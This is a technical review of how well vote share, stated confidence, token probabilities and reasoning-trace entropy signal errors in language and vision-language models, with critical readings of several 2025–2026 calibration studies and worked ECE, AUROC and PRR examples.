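Agreement among samples is least reliable as a sign that an answer is right when the question is beyond the model's knowledge. Strong models also make mistakes on questions they usually answer correctly, and repeated sampling is better suited to finding those.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph. The questions come in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to succeed on every attempt at every prompt in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five scored 100%.

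These figures are consistent with failures scattered across families. Four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed in 89% of cases, which is not far from the observed average. If the model had instead failed every time in a few families, the strict score would have stayed near 97% and the lenient score could not have reached 100%. Each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family.

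Repeated sampling works well on this kind of error. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. A single sample is wrong one time in ten, and nothing marks it as wrong. In a vote of five samples, the wrong answers win less than 1% of the time. If one of the five is wrong, the vote share drops to 0.8, and an overseer can see that the answer is less certain than it looked.

However, the drop from 97% to 86% can include errors a model makes every time, as well as cases where it disagrees with itself. A model that always failed one prompt in a family and always passed the other three would fail the family under the strict rule, even though its answers to each prompt never changed. Ten samples of the failed prompt would all give the same wrong answer. To expose that error, someone would have to change the wording or the picture instead of repeating the same prompt.

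## Does longer reasoning make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

Voting requires many runs, but a model can state its confidence at the end of a single run. If longer reasoning made that number trustworthy, an overseer could get a warning of errors with little computation, perhaps even of some errors that every sample repeats. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were overconfident, and became more confident in their wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

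Much of this conflict arises because "longer reasoning" can mean using a model trained to reason instead of an ordinary one, giving the same model a larger reasoning budget, or inserting text that keeps a model from finishing. The answer is not the same for all three. Even within one comparison, a model's average confidence can move closer to its accuracy while its stated confidence in its remaining wrong answers rises.

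### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. One pair was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 system. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) contained simple factual questions, and the other four came from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

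Yoon and colleagues report that, across six models and six datasets, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly raises accuracy on them. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it seldom went below 55%, and its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

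The count of 33 is slightly too high. All three exceptions concern AUROC, but the full results also show R1-Distill-Qwen with a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). A more serious problem is that the tables give identical figures, to three decimals, for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on, across all six datasets. One model's figures were probably copied from the other's, which would leave 30 real comparisons. The duplication also casts doubt on the best-controlled comparison, between the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off. However, the researchers ran a second version in which models gave only the verbal label, and there Qwen3's figures differ from QwQ's. In that version, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

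The result depends heavily on how the researchers asked for confidence. When the models wrote their own probability instead of picking a range, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE on NonambigQA in three of the four pairs tested. GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than its counterpart (0.306 against 0.217), and two other pairs were nearly level. The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all four pairs, for instance 0.770 against 0.672 for the Qwen2.5 pair. So when models chose their own numbers, reasoning made their confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but generally did not bring it closer to their actual accuracy. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100 and measured mainly ECE, so this improvement would have been hard to see in their results.

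Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated two kinds of training that produce reasoning models. They compared ordinary models with models trained to imitate long reasoning traces, and then with models that had gone through reinforcement learning as well. On 60 AIME problems, each attempted five times, calibration improved greatly. But much of that improvement could have come from accuracy alone, as a property of ECE makes clear. If $w_m$ is the share of answers in bin $m$, then

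$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)\Bigr| = |\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}|$$

On the right-hand side, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, and on the left it cannot. ECE is therefore never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, and average confidence can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE. Applied to the AIME results, this gives the last column:

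| Model | Kind of training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of reasoning traces | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

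DeepSeek-V3 was so overconfident that its average stated confidence was probably close to the limit of 0.80. A model that kept stating 80% confidence while its accuracy rose from 23% to 68% would cut its gap from 0.57 to 0.12 without getting any better at identifying its mistakes. But AUROC also rose, from 0.80 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.94 for R1, and from 0.70 to 0.81 to 0.93 along the 32B series, so accuracy was not the only thing that improved. The Skywork model was less accurate than the model it was built from but had a lower ECE, which suggests that its stated confidence fell.

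On factual questions, the two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of models. Yoon and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Zeng and colleagues found it worse calibrated on two other factual tests. Its expected calibration error was 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for language models, and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA.

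Question difficulty explains much of this. R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% of TriviaQA right but only 7% of SimpleQA. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% can look well calibrated on the first test but not on the second. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.611, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.615, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

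The two models also attempted different questions. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the ordinary 32B model declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times, and Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions. The reasoning model's score therefore includes many questions that the ordinary model declined, probably because they were harder. Size also matters, since DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than these two models, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both factual sets.

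### How confidence changes as the trace unfolds

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself improves the stated confidence. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the factual sets, where early cuts reduce accuracy only slightly.

In one example, a model is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Its answer is correct, Cleisthenes, at every point in the trace, but its confidence rises when the trace identifies him as the council's creator, falls when Pericles comes up as another candidate, and rises again when the model rules out Pericles because the council already existed by his time.

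Across whole test sets, the reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace. AUROC trended upward and, except in Qwen3, ECE trended downward. The ordinary models' chains of thought showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning. Progress was measured as a fraction of each trace, whose length the model chose, so halfway through a short trace counts the same as halfway through a long one. The result therefore doesn't imply that a model with long traces is better calibrated than one with short traces.

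Every number in this experiment concerns an answer the model has already produced. Confidence stated before any attempt is closer to a forecast of whether the model can solve the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a training method that treats confidence before and after an attempt as separate quantities and trains each toward its own target.

To find out which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces mattered, Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 edit them and gave the edited versions back to R1-Distill-Qwen for a final answer and confidence. One edit removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the content. Another removed every detour, alternative and reversal, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In a further test, they left out the passage at the end in which the model assesses its own confidence.

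| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without detours and alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

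Removing the detours hurt calibration the most. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly worse with the edited trace than with no trace. This makes sense because the edited trace contains only the case for the answer, and the model bases its confidence on the text in front of it. The paragraph about Pericles helps the model estimate how likely it is to be right, even though it contributes nothing to the answer. The self-assessment at the end had little effect on calibration.

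The researchers also put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's exploratory reasoning into the prompts of three models that were not trained to reason at length. All three models became better calibrated on both factual sets. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two points. This is better evidence that the reasoning improves calibration than the comparison between models is, because the weights stay the same and accuracy hardly changes.

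Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning by appending "Wait" to finished traces, a method Muennighoff and colleagues had used to raise accuracy. Yoon's team suggests that the quality of the exploration matters more than its quantity. A simpler possibility is that the finished traces had already covered the plausible alternatives, so continuing them added nothing new.

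### Larger budgets for the same model

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, on five sets of questions. All four were overconfident on the harder sets. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across the sets was −1, which is what one would expect if it stated nearly the same high confidence on every set, so that its calibration error depended only on how many questions it got wrong. Claude had a weaker correlation, −0.69, and was the best calibrated of the four overall.

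Only Claude and o3-mini allowed enough control over the reasoning budget to compare low, medium and high effort. On average across the two models and five question sets, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The results are therefore more mixed than the abstract's claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several implicit steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, where thinking for longer can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more.

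The claim about overconfidence is based mainly on SimpleQA and on the questions a model answered wrongly at every effort level. On those questions accuracy is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. That average rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is a real change because the questions are the same throughout, though it is a small one for Claude.

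Both models date from early 2025, so the effect may differ in size in models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 always reason, so researchers can compare their effort levels but can't test them without reasoning.

Lacombe and colleagues controlled reasoning more finely, varying Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens, but they measured a different kind of confidence. They mainly used 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many of their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid each statement's label and asked the model to guess it. They then scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and called the model overconfident if its average score was higher than the scientists'.

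By this measure, overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, where the model guessed how sure experts are that various substances and exposures cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each of these accuracy figures has a standard error of almost three points, so the early gain could be due to chance.

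Lacombe and colleagues count the model as overconfident if it guesses "very high" for a statement that the scientists labelled "medium", even if it would have given that guess only a 30% chance of being right. They never asked the model for that probability. Their experiment shows that some reasoning made Gemini rate climate science as more settled than the scientists do, which matters to anyone who asks a model how strong the evidence is. It does not test whether the model can detect its own wrong answers. With web search, the model's accuracy jumped to 88.3%, possibly because the labelled sentences are online.

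### The lock-in hypothesis

One explanation for rising overconfidence is that a language model settles on an answer early and then generates reasoning that supports it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalizes this idea. It assumes that the language model first samples a hypothesis and that each later token depends on that hypothesis and the text so far, so supporting text becomes increasingly likely. It also assumes that the model's final stated confidence increases with the consistency of what it has written. Under these assumptions, confidence rises with the length of the trace, while the chance of being right does not change.

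The part about accuracy is an assumption, however, because the formal model doesn't let the reasoner change its answer. Real models do change their answers, as the authors acknowledge. The hypothesis may still hold for some questions. When asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes with a confidence of 1.0, both without reasoning and after a short chain of thought. Lock-in would also fit Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

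The experiment that accompanies the theory is weak. It used 47 trick questions and varied the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, by instruction: answer directly, write two or three sentences, go step by step, or try several approaches and check them. Only 42% of all the replies in the study could be scored. A hedged reply without a number counted as invalid, so the scoring probably removed some of the doubt it was supposed to measure. Adding the reported accuracy to the reported gap gives the model's average confidence:

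| Instruction | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on the ECE in the last column, which shows calibration getting worse with a little reasoning and then recovering. But ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and here it is smaller in every row, so the two columns cannot describe the same answers. If the gap is correct, the most thorough reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The improvement came entirely from higher accuracy, which ranged from 46% to 74% across the instructions,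 while stated confidence stayed between 95% and 99%.

### Better calibration with surer mistakes

An example shows how more reasoning can improve average calibration and still make the remaining errors look more convincing. At low effort, a model answers 100 questions. It gets 50 right, each with a stated confidence of 0.90, and 50 wrong, each with 0.80. Its average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy 0.50, a gap of 0.35. At high effort it gets 80 right with a confidence of 0.95 and 20 wrong with 0.90. Now the average confidence is

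$$\frac{80 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.90}{100} = 0.94$$

and accuracy is 0.80, so the gap has shrunk to 0.14. Yet the typical wrong answer now comes with 90% confidence instead of 80%. A researcher who reports the gap will conclude that reasoning helps calibration, and one who looks only at wrong answers will conclude that it breeds overconfidence. Mei and colleagues' results have roughly this shape, with a better average and higher confidence on the questions that stay wrong.

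AUROC is 1 at both effort levels in this example, since every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But suppose an overseer had used the low-effort answers to set a rule of accepting anything above 0.85. The rule accepts all the right answers and no wrong ones at low effort, but at high effort it also accepts all 20 errors. The overseer would have to use graded answers to find a new threshold for each effort setting, and the range of thresholds that separate right answers from wrong ones is only five points wide at high effort, down from ten.

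Surer mistakes are not even proof of bad calibration. Imagine a model that at low effort says 60% on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. With more effort it says 90% on 80 of them, getting 72 right, and 50% on the other 20, getting 10 right. It is perfectly calibrated both times. But its 18 remaining errors now have an average confidence of

$$\frac{8 \times 0.90 + 10 \times 0.50}{18} \approx 0.68$$

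where before they had 0.60. Reasoning turns up considerations that usually point toward the right answer and occasionally point away from it. When they mislead, a reasonable reasoner becomes surer of something false. To tell this apart from a fault in the model, one has to look at all the answers given with 90% confidence and check how many are right.

The models in Mei and colleagues' study did not do well on that test. As reasoning effort increased, the models gave a larger share of their answers with a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and accuracy fell in some parts of that range, such as 90% to 95%. So the rise in confidence was more than the harmless effect in the last example, at least for o3-mini, which accounted for most of the rise.

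### Words that go with higher confidence

Since a model's confidence depends on the text of its trace, particular phrases might raise or lower it regardless of the argument. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, searched for such phrases in nine open models answering 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They counted the phrases of one to five words in each trace and fitted a regression that predicts confidence from the counts, so a phrase with a positive weight is associated with higher confidence. They used answer probability as the measure of confidence because stated confidence had performed poorly in their early tests.

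In a Llama model trained on R1's traces, "wait" and "hmm" had positive weights, meaning they went with higher confidence, and "perhaps" had a strongly negative one. In the corresponding Qwen model, phrases such as "answer, wait, let" went with higher confidence and "really stuck" with much lower confidence. The result for "wait" is surprising because the word seems to express doubt, but models may mostly use it before a check that confirms what they already had. However, the same phrase often had a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in another.

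A regression cannot show that the words cause the confidence, so Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid its five most confidence-raising phrases and had it answer the questions again. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, and the researchers concluded that the phrases have a causal effect. But ECE also fell in five of the nine when they told the models to use the phrases. Qwen3's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 with the phrases discouraged and to 0.167 with them encouraged. If the words were producing the overconfidence, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. An extra instruction of any kind may have changed how the models reasoned. In the distilled Llama model, avoiding the phrases also cut accuracy from 62% to 25%, so its much lower ECE should not count as an improvement.

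Yoon and colleagues' edited traces are better evidence that wording matters, because the edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" while trying to leave the argument unchanged. R1-Distill-Qwen then became overconfident, and on TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Its AUROC still rose from 0.782 to 0.837, because the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong. The hedges had kept the average confidence realistic, but they had also made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. Training a model to sound less hesitant might therefore damage its calibration without making its errors harder to identify.

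### Asking for a second look

If a finished trace contains signs of doubt that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, a fresh reading might catch them. Mei and colleagues tested this with the second pass that lowered the confidence in the Jasper Johns example from 75% to 20%. They gave a new session of the same model the question, the first answer and its reasoning, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model could not change the answer. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt that asked for flaws in the reasoning, and a third that also asked for flaws but withheld the first confidence.

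Averaged over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the neutral prompt slightly increased expected calibration error (ECE), and both prompts asking for flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, while Claude became more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

A GPQA chemistry question that all three models got wrong shows the difference. o3-mini initially gave 95% confidence in its answer. Its confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral review, fell to 75% when the prompt asked for flaws, and was 80% when the prompt left out the earlier number. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts, and each time it praised the chemistry. If a model rates its argument as convincing when writing it, it may well do so again when rereading it.

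The improvement in the other two models may also be less useful than it looks. If a critical prompt lowers confidence in every answer by 15 points, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated but still ranks its answers in the same order, and anyone could subtract 15 points without a second run. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors for the second pass but not AUROC, so their results can't rule this out. On StrategyQA, where the models were mostly right, the prompt that withheld the first confidence made calibration slightly worse, as it would if it also lowered confidence in correct answers.

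A review of o3-mini's reasoning has a further limit, because customers can't read the model's actual trace. Mei and colleagues instead asked the model to include its reasoning in the reply. The second pass examined that account, which could have left out alternatives and hesitations from the hidden trace.

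## What do token probabilities and the reasoning itself reveal after long reasoning?

A model's token probabilities might show doubt that its stated confidence leaves out. When a model answers directly, the probabilities of the answer tokens show this doubt fairly well. After a long reasoning trace they often don't, because the trace has usually already revealed the answer. Researchers have therefore started to look for doubt in the trace itself, using its token probabilities, length and wording.

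### Scoring the answer's tokens

Let $y_1, \dots, y_L$ be the tokens of the final answer, $x$ the question and $r$ the reasoning trace, if there is one. *Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, r)$$

Every factor is at most 1, so longer answers tend to score lower whether or not they are right. *Perplexity* corrects for this by averaging the logarithms:

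$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, r)\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less confidence. Both measures use only the tokens that the model wrote. *Mean token entropy* also takes in the alternatives, by averaging the entropy of the whole distribution at each position:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl[-\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x, r)\ln P(v \mid y_{<l}, x, r)\Bigr]$$

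Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and a single alternative token has all the remaining probability at each position. The sequence probability is 0.45 and the perplexity is 1.49. The two entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, so the mean token entropy is 0.51 nats.

### How a trace gives the answer away

Take the question about the distance between Henry's two stops. Suppose 70% of a model's traces conclude that it is 25 miles and 30% conclude that it is 40, and that after each trace the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99. Any single run then shows an answer probability of 0.99, including the runs that end in 40. But the overall chance that the model answers 25 is

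$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

After the model has reasoned, the probability it gives its answer is $P(a \mid x, r)$, which measures how predictable the answer $a$ to question $x$ is from one particular reasoning trace $r$. Most of the uncertainty is about which trace the model will write, and one run contains only one trace. Vote share estimates $P(a \mid x)$, the answer's probability averaged over traces, because every new sample draws a new trace.

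The same split holds for entropy. If $A$ is the answer and $R$ the trace,

$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid x, R) + I(A; R \mid x)$$

where the last term, the *mutual information*, is the part of the uncertainty about the answer that the choice of trace settles. In the example, the total is 0.61 nats and the first term on the right is only 0.06. Someone who measures only the answer's tokens therefore misses about nine tenths of the uncertainty. Drawing ten samples and averaging their answer probabilities doesn't help, since each one would still be 0.99. The samples have to be compared with one another.

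### The evidence from models that read images

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on vision-language models, which take a picture along with the text. They measured how well each signal ranks answers with the *prediction rejection ratio*, or PRR. To compute it, one withholds the least confident answers first and plots the error rate as more and more answers drop out. A useful signal makes the error rate fall quickly. The ratio compares this with a perfect ranking, which would withhold all the wrong answers first:

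$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the signal's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the perfect curve}}$$

A random ranking has a PRR of 0, a perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, and a signal that tends to rank right answers below wrong ones has a negative PRR. In the earlier calibration example, the three right answers had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones had 0.7 and 0.5. As the answers drop out one at a time, least confident first, the error rate among the rest goes from 40% to 25%, 33%, 0 and 0. With a perfect ranking it would go to 25%, 0, 0 and 0, and with a random one it would stay at 40% on average. The reductions relative to random ranking add up to 102 percentage points for the signal and 135 for the perfect ranking, so the signal's PRR is 0.75.

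The central comparison was between two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B: an instruct model that answered directly and a model trained to reason first. The questions came from four sets, covering breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge about a pictured scene (OK-VQA), expert-level exam questions presented as images (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and mathematics with figures (MathVista). For self-reported confidence, the researchers used a close variant of Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking the model whether its own answer is true. Vote share came from ten samples. Each cell gives the PRR for the instruct model and then for the reasoning model:

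| Questions | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Self-reported confidence | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.735 → 0.086 | 0.709 → 0.538 | 0.525 → 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.510 → 0.065 | 0.465 → 0.190 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.479 → 0.403 | 0.380 → 0.112 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.413 → −0.056 | 0.473 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.767 |

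On MathVista, the reasoning model got more questions right (80% versus 64%), but its answer probabilities ranked its answers no better than chance. Vote share more than doubled its score.

Welch and colleagues also kept the weights fixed by prompting each of four instruct models to answer either directly or after a short chain of thought. Sequence probability performed worse with the chain of thought in all 16 combinations of model and question set. For the 8B model on MathVista, the score for sequence probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219, while the score for vote share rose from 0.345 to 0.684. The drop for sequence probability was smaller than in the model trained to reason.

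Calibration changed in the same direction. Sequence probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of three signals in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, but vote share had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. Reasoning also lowered vote share's ECE in every combination.

### Is the settled trace really the cause?

Longer traces tended to have lower answer probabilities, so length alone does not explain the rise in confidence. The reasoning model's results also suggest that length is not the cause. Its traces averaged about 1,900 tokens on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where sequence probability lost little of its usefulness as a measure of uncertainty, and about 130 on the pet photographs, where it lost the most.

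Welch and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer during reasoning on MathVista. It rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended in a right or wrong answer. An equal rise alone would not change how the answers rank, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so high ones have little room to grow. Two answers that would have had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 without a trace may end up at 0.998 and 0.997, where accidents of wording can decide which is higher.

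The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers masked every exact mention of the predicted answer in the trace, kept the answer fixed, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. On the OK-VQA questions where the trace mentioned the answer, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.141 with the full trace, 0.475 with the answer masked, and 0.210 with random masking. The PRR was 0.498 when the model answered without a trace, so masking the answer recovered nearly all of the PRR lost with the full trace.

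Masking explicit mentions of the answer recovered much less on MathVista. The PRR rose from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without a trace, plausibly because a trace that ends in "60 − 20 − 15 =" reveals the answer without stating it. Random masking lowered the PRR to −0.032, but it may also destroy steps that the model needs. Explicit mentions therefore matter a great deal for short factual answers, while subtler cues would have to explain most of the loss on mathematics.

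Welch and colleagues showed an extreme version of this effect by having the model reason and answer several times in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. After a single round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, although the model had not become more accurate. So asking a model to "think again" in the same conversation can make its answer look certain merely because the conversation already contains that answer.

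### Exceptions, and how far the finding applies to text

Vote share is less dependable in these results than the paper suggests by calling it "robust". With chain-of-thought prompting, it got worse in all four combinations that used the pet photographs and improved in the other 12. Naming a breed takes little reasoning, and a model that mistakes one breed for another may do so in every sample. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the averaged token probabilities of ten samples improved from 0.447 to 0.556 in the reasoning model, where vote share scored 0.455. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, self-reported confidence after a chain of thought had a higher PRR than vote share on three of the four sets, including 0.711 against 0.501 on MathVista. But vote share had the higher rank correlation with correctness on all four.

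The strength of the effect also seems to depend on how developers trained the model. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked four models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, then tested whether the entropy of the answer separated false "yes" answers from true ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.492 for the reasoning version. It was 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B, which also reasons before answering. Singal describes this as "no collapse", but there was no version of GLM without reasoning to compare it with, so 0.716 could be a drop. The figures for the two reasoning models are also rough, because Qwen gave only 34 false "yes" answers and GLM gave 35.

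Singal always took the top-scoring token and left open whether random sampling would restore the signal. Welch and colleagues sampled the same Qwen reasoning model at a temperature of 1.0, and answer probabilities were still a weak signal on three of their four sets, so random sampling is unlikely to restore it.

The arithmetic in the Henry example doesn't depend on a picture, so the same problem should arise in text. The evidence from text is more limited but consistent with this. Althoubi reports that in the 8B version of Qwen3, a higher answer probability even predicted error when reasoning was on. Althoubi also cites Bahuguna's measurement of small text models that answered after a chain of thought. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the models favored the answer token they gave by a median margin of 20.5 nats, a probability ratio of about 800 million to one. The margin was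 just as large in samples that agreed with the majority.

Answer entropy is erratic in text models. Within a single model, Althoubi found AUROCs from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the questions. The two models with the worst averages were both versions of Gemma-3, which had no reasoning training, so long reasoning can't be the only cause of poor results. Because a good result on one task is little evidence that the measure will work on another, an overseer would have to test it on each model and task before relying on it.

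### Entropy along the trace

If a model resolves its uncertainty while reasoning, the final answer may no longer show it, but the token probabilities at the steps where the model resolved it still may. The natural measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the whole trace. This average will be high if the model had several plausible continuations at many steps, even if it is nearly certain of the final answer by the time it writes it.

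In Singal's experiment on photographs, trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.647 for the Qwen reasoning model, compared with 0.492 for answer entropy. For GLM, the figures were 0.759 and 0.716. On a small set of open-ended questions about pictures, trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.733, while answer entropy was below chance at 0.467. The signal from the traces was modest and didn't make up for what was lost through reasoning. When Singal withheld Qwen's unanswered questions and its longest traces, the remaining 63% of answers were 93.8% accurate. The instruct model's answers, filtered by answer entropy to the same share, were 96.7% accurate.

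*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on text. Three reasoning models of roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, so a score that only grows with length can seem to measure doubt. To check for this, the researchers sorted the outputs by length into ten groups and computed the AUROC within each group.

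| Signal from one run | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The entropy of a reasoning trace contains information about errors that its length does not. Across all outputs, the number of tokens predicts errors about as well as entropy does. Among outputs of similar length, mean entropy still predicts errors almost as well, but the number of tokens is nearly useless because it barely varies.

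The *U-Lens* in the last row is the researchers' own method, which reads the model's internal activations. They found the directions in the model's internal state that make words expressing doubt more likely, and those that do the same for words expressing certainty. They then subtracted one from the other to get four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The score is how far the internal state points along these directions when the trace ends, multiplied by the trace's mean entropy. Computing it requires the model's weights but no graded answers. The gain over plain entropy is consistent across the three models but not large, at about three points.

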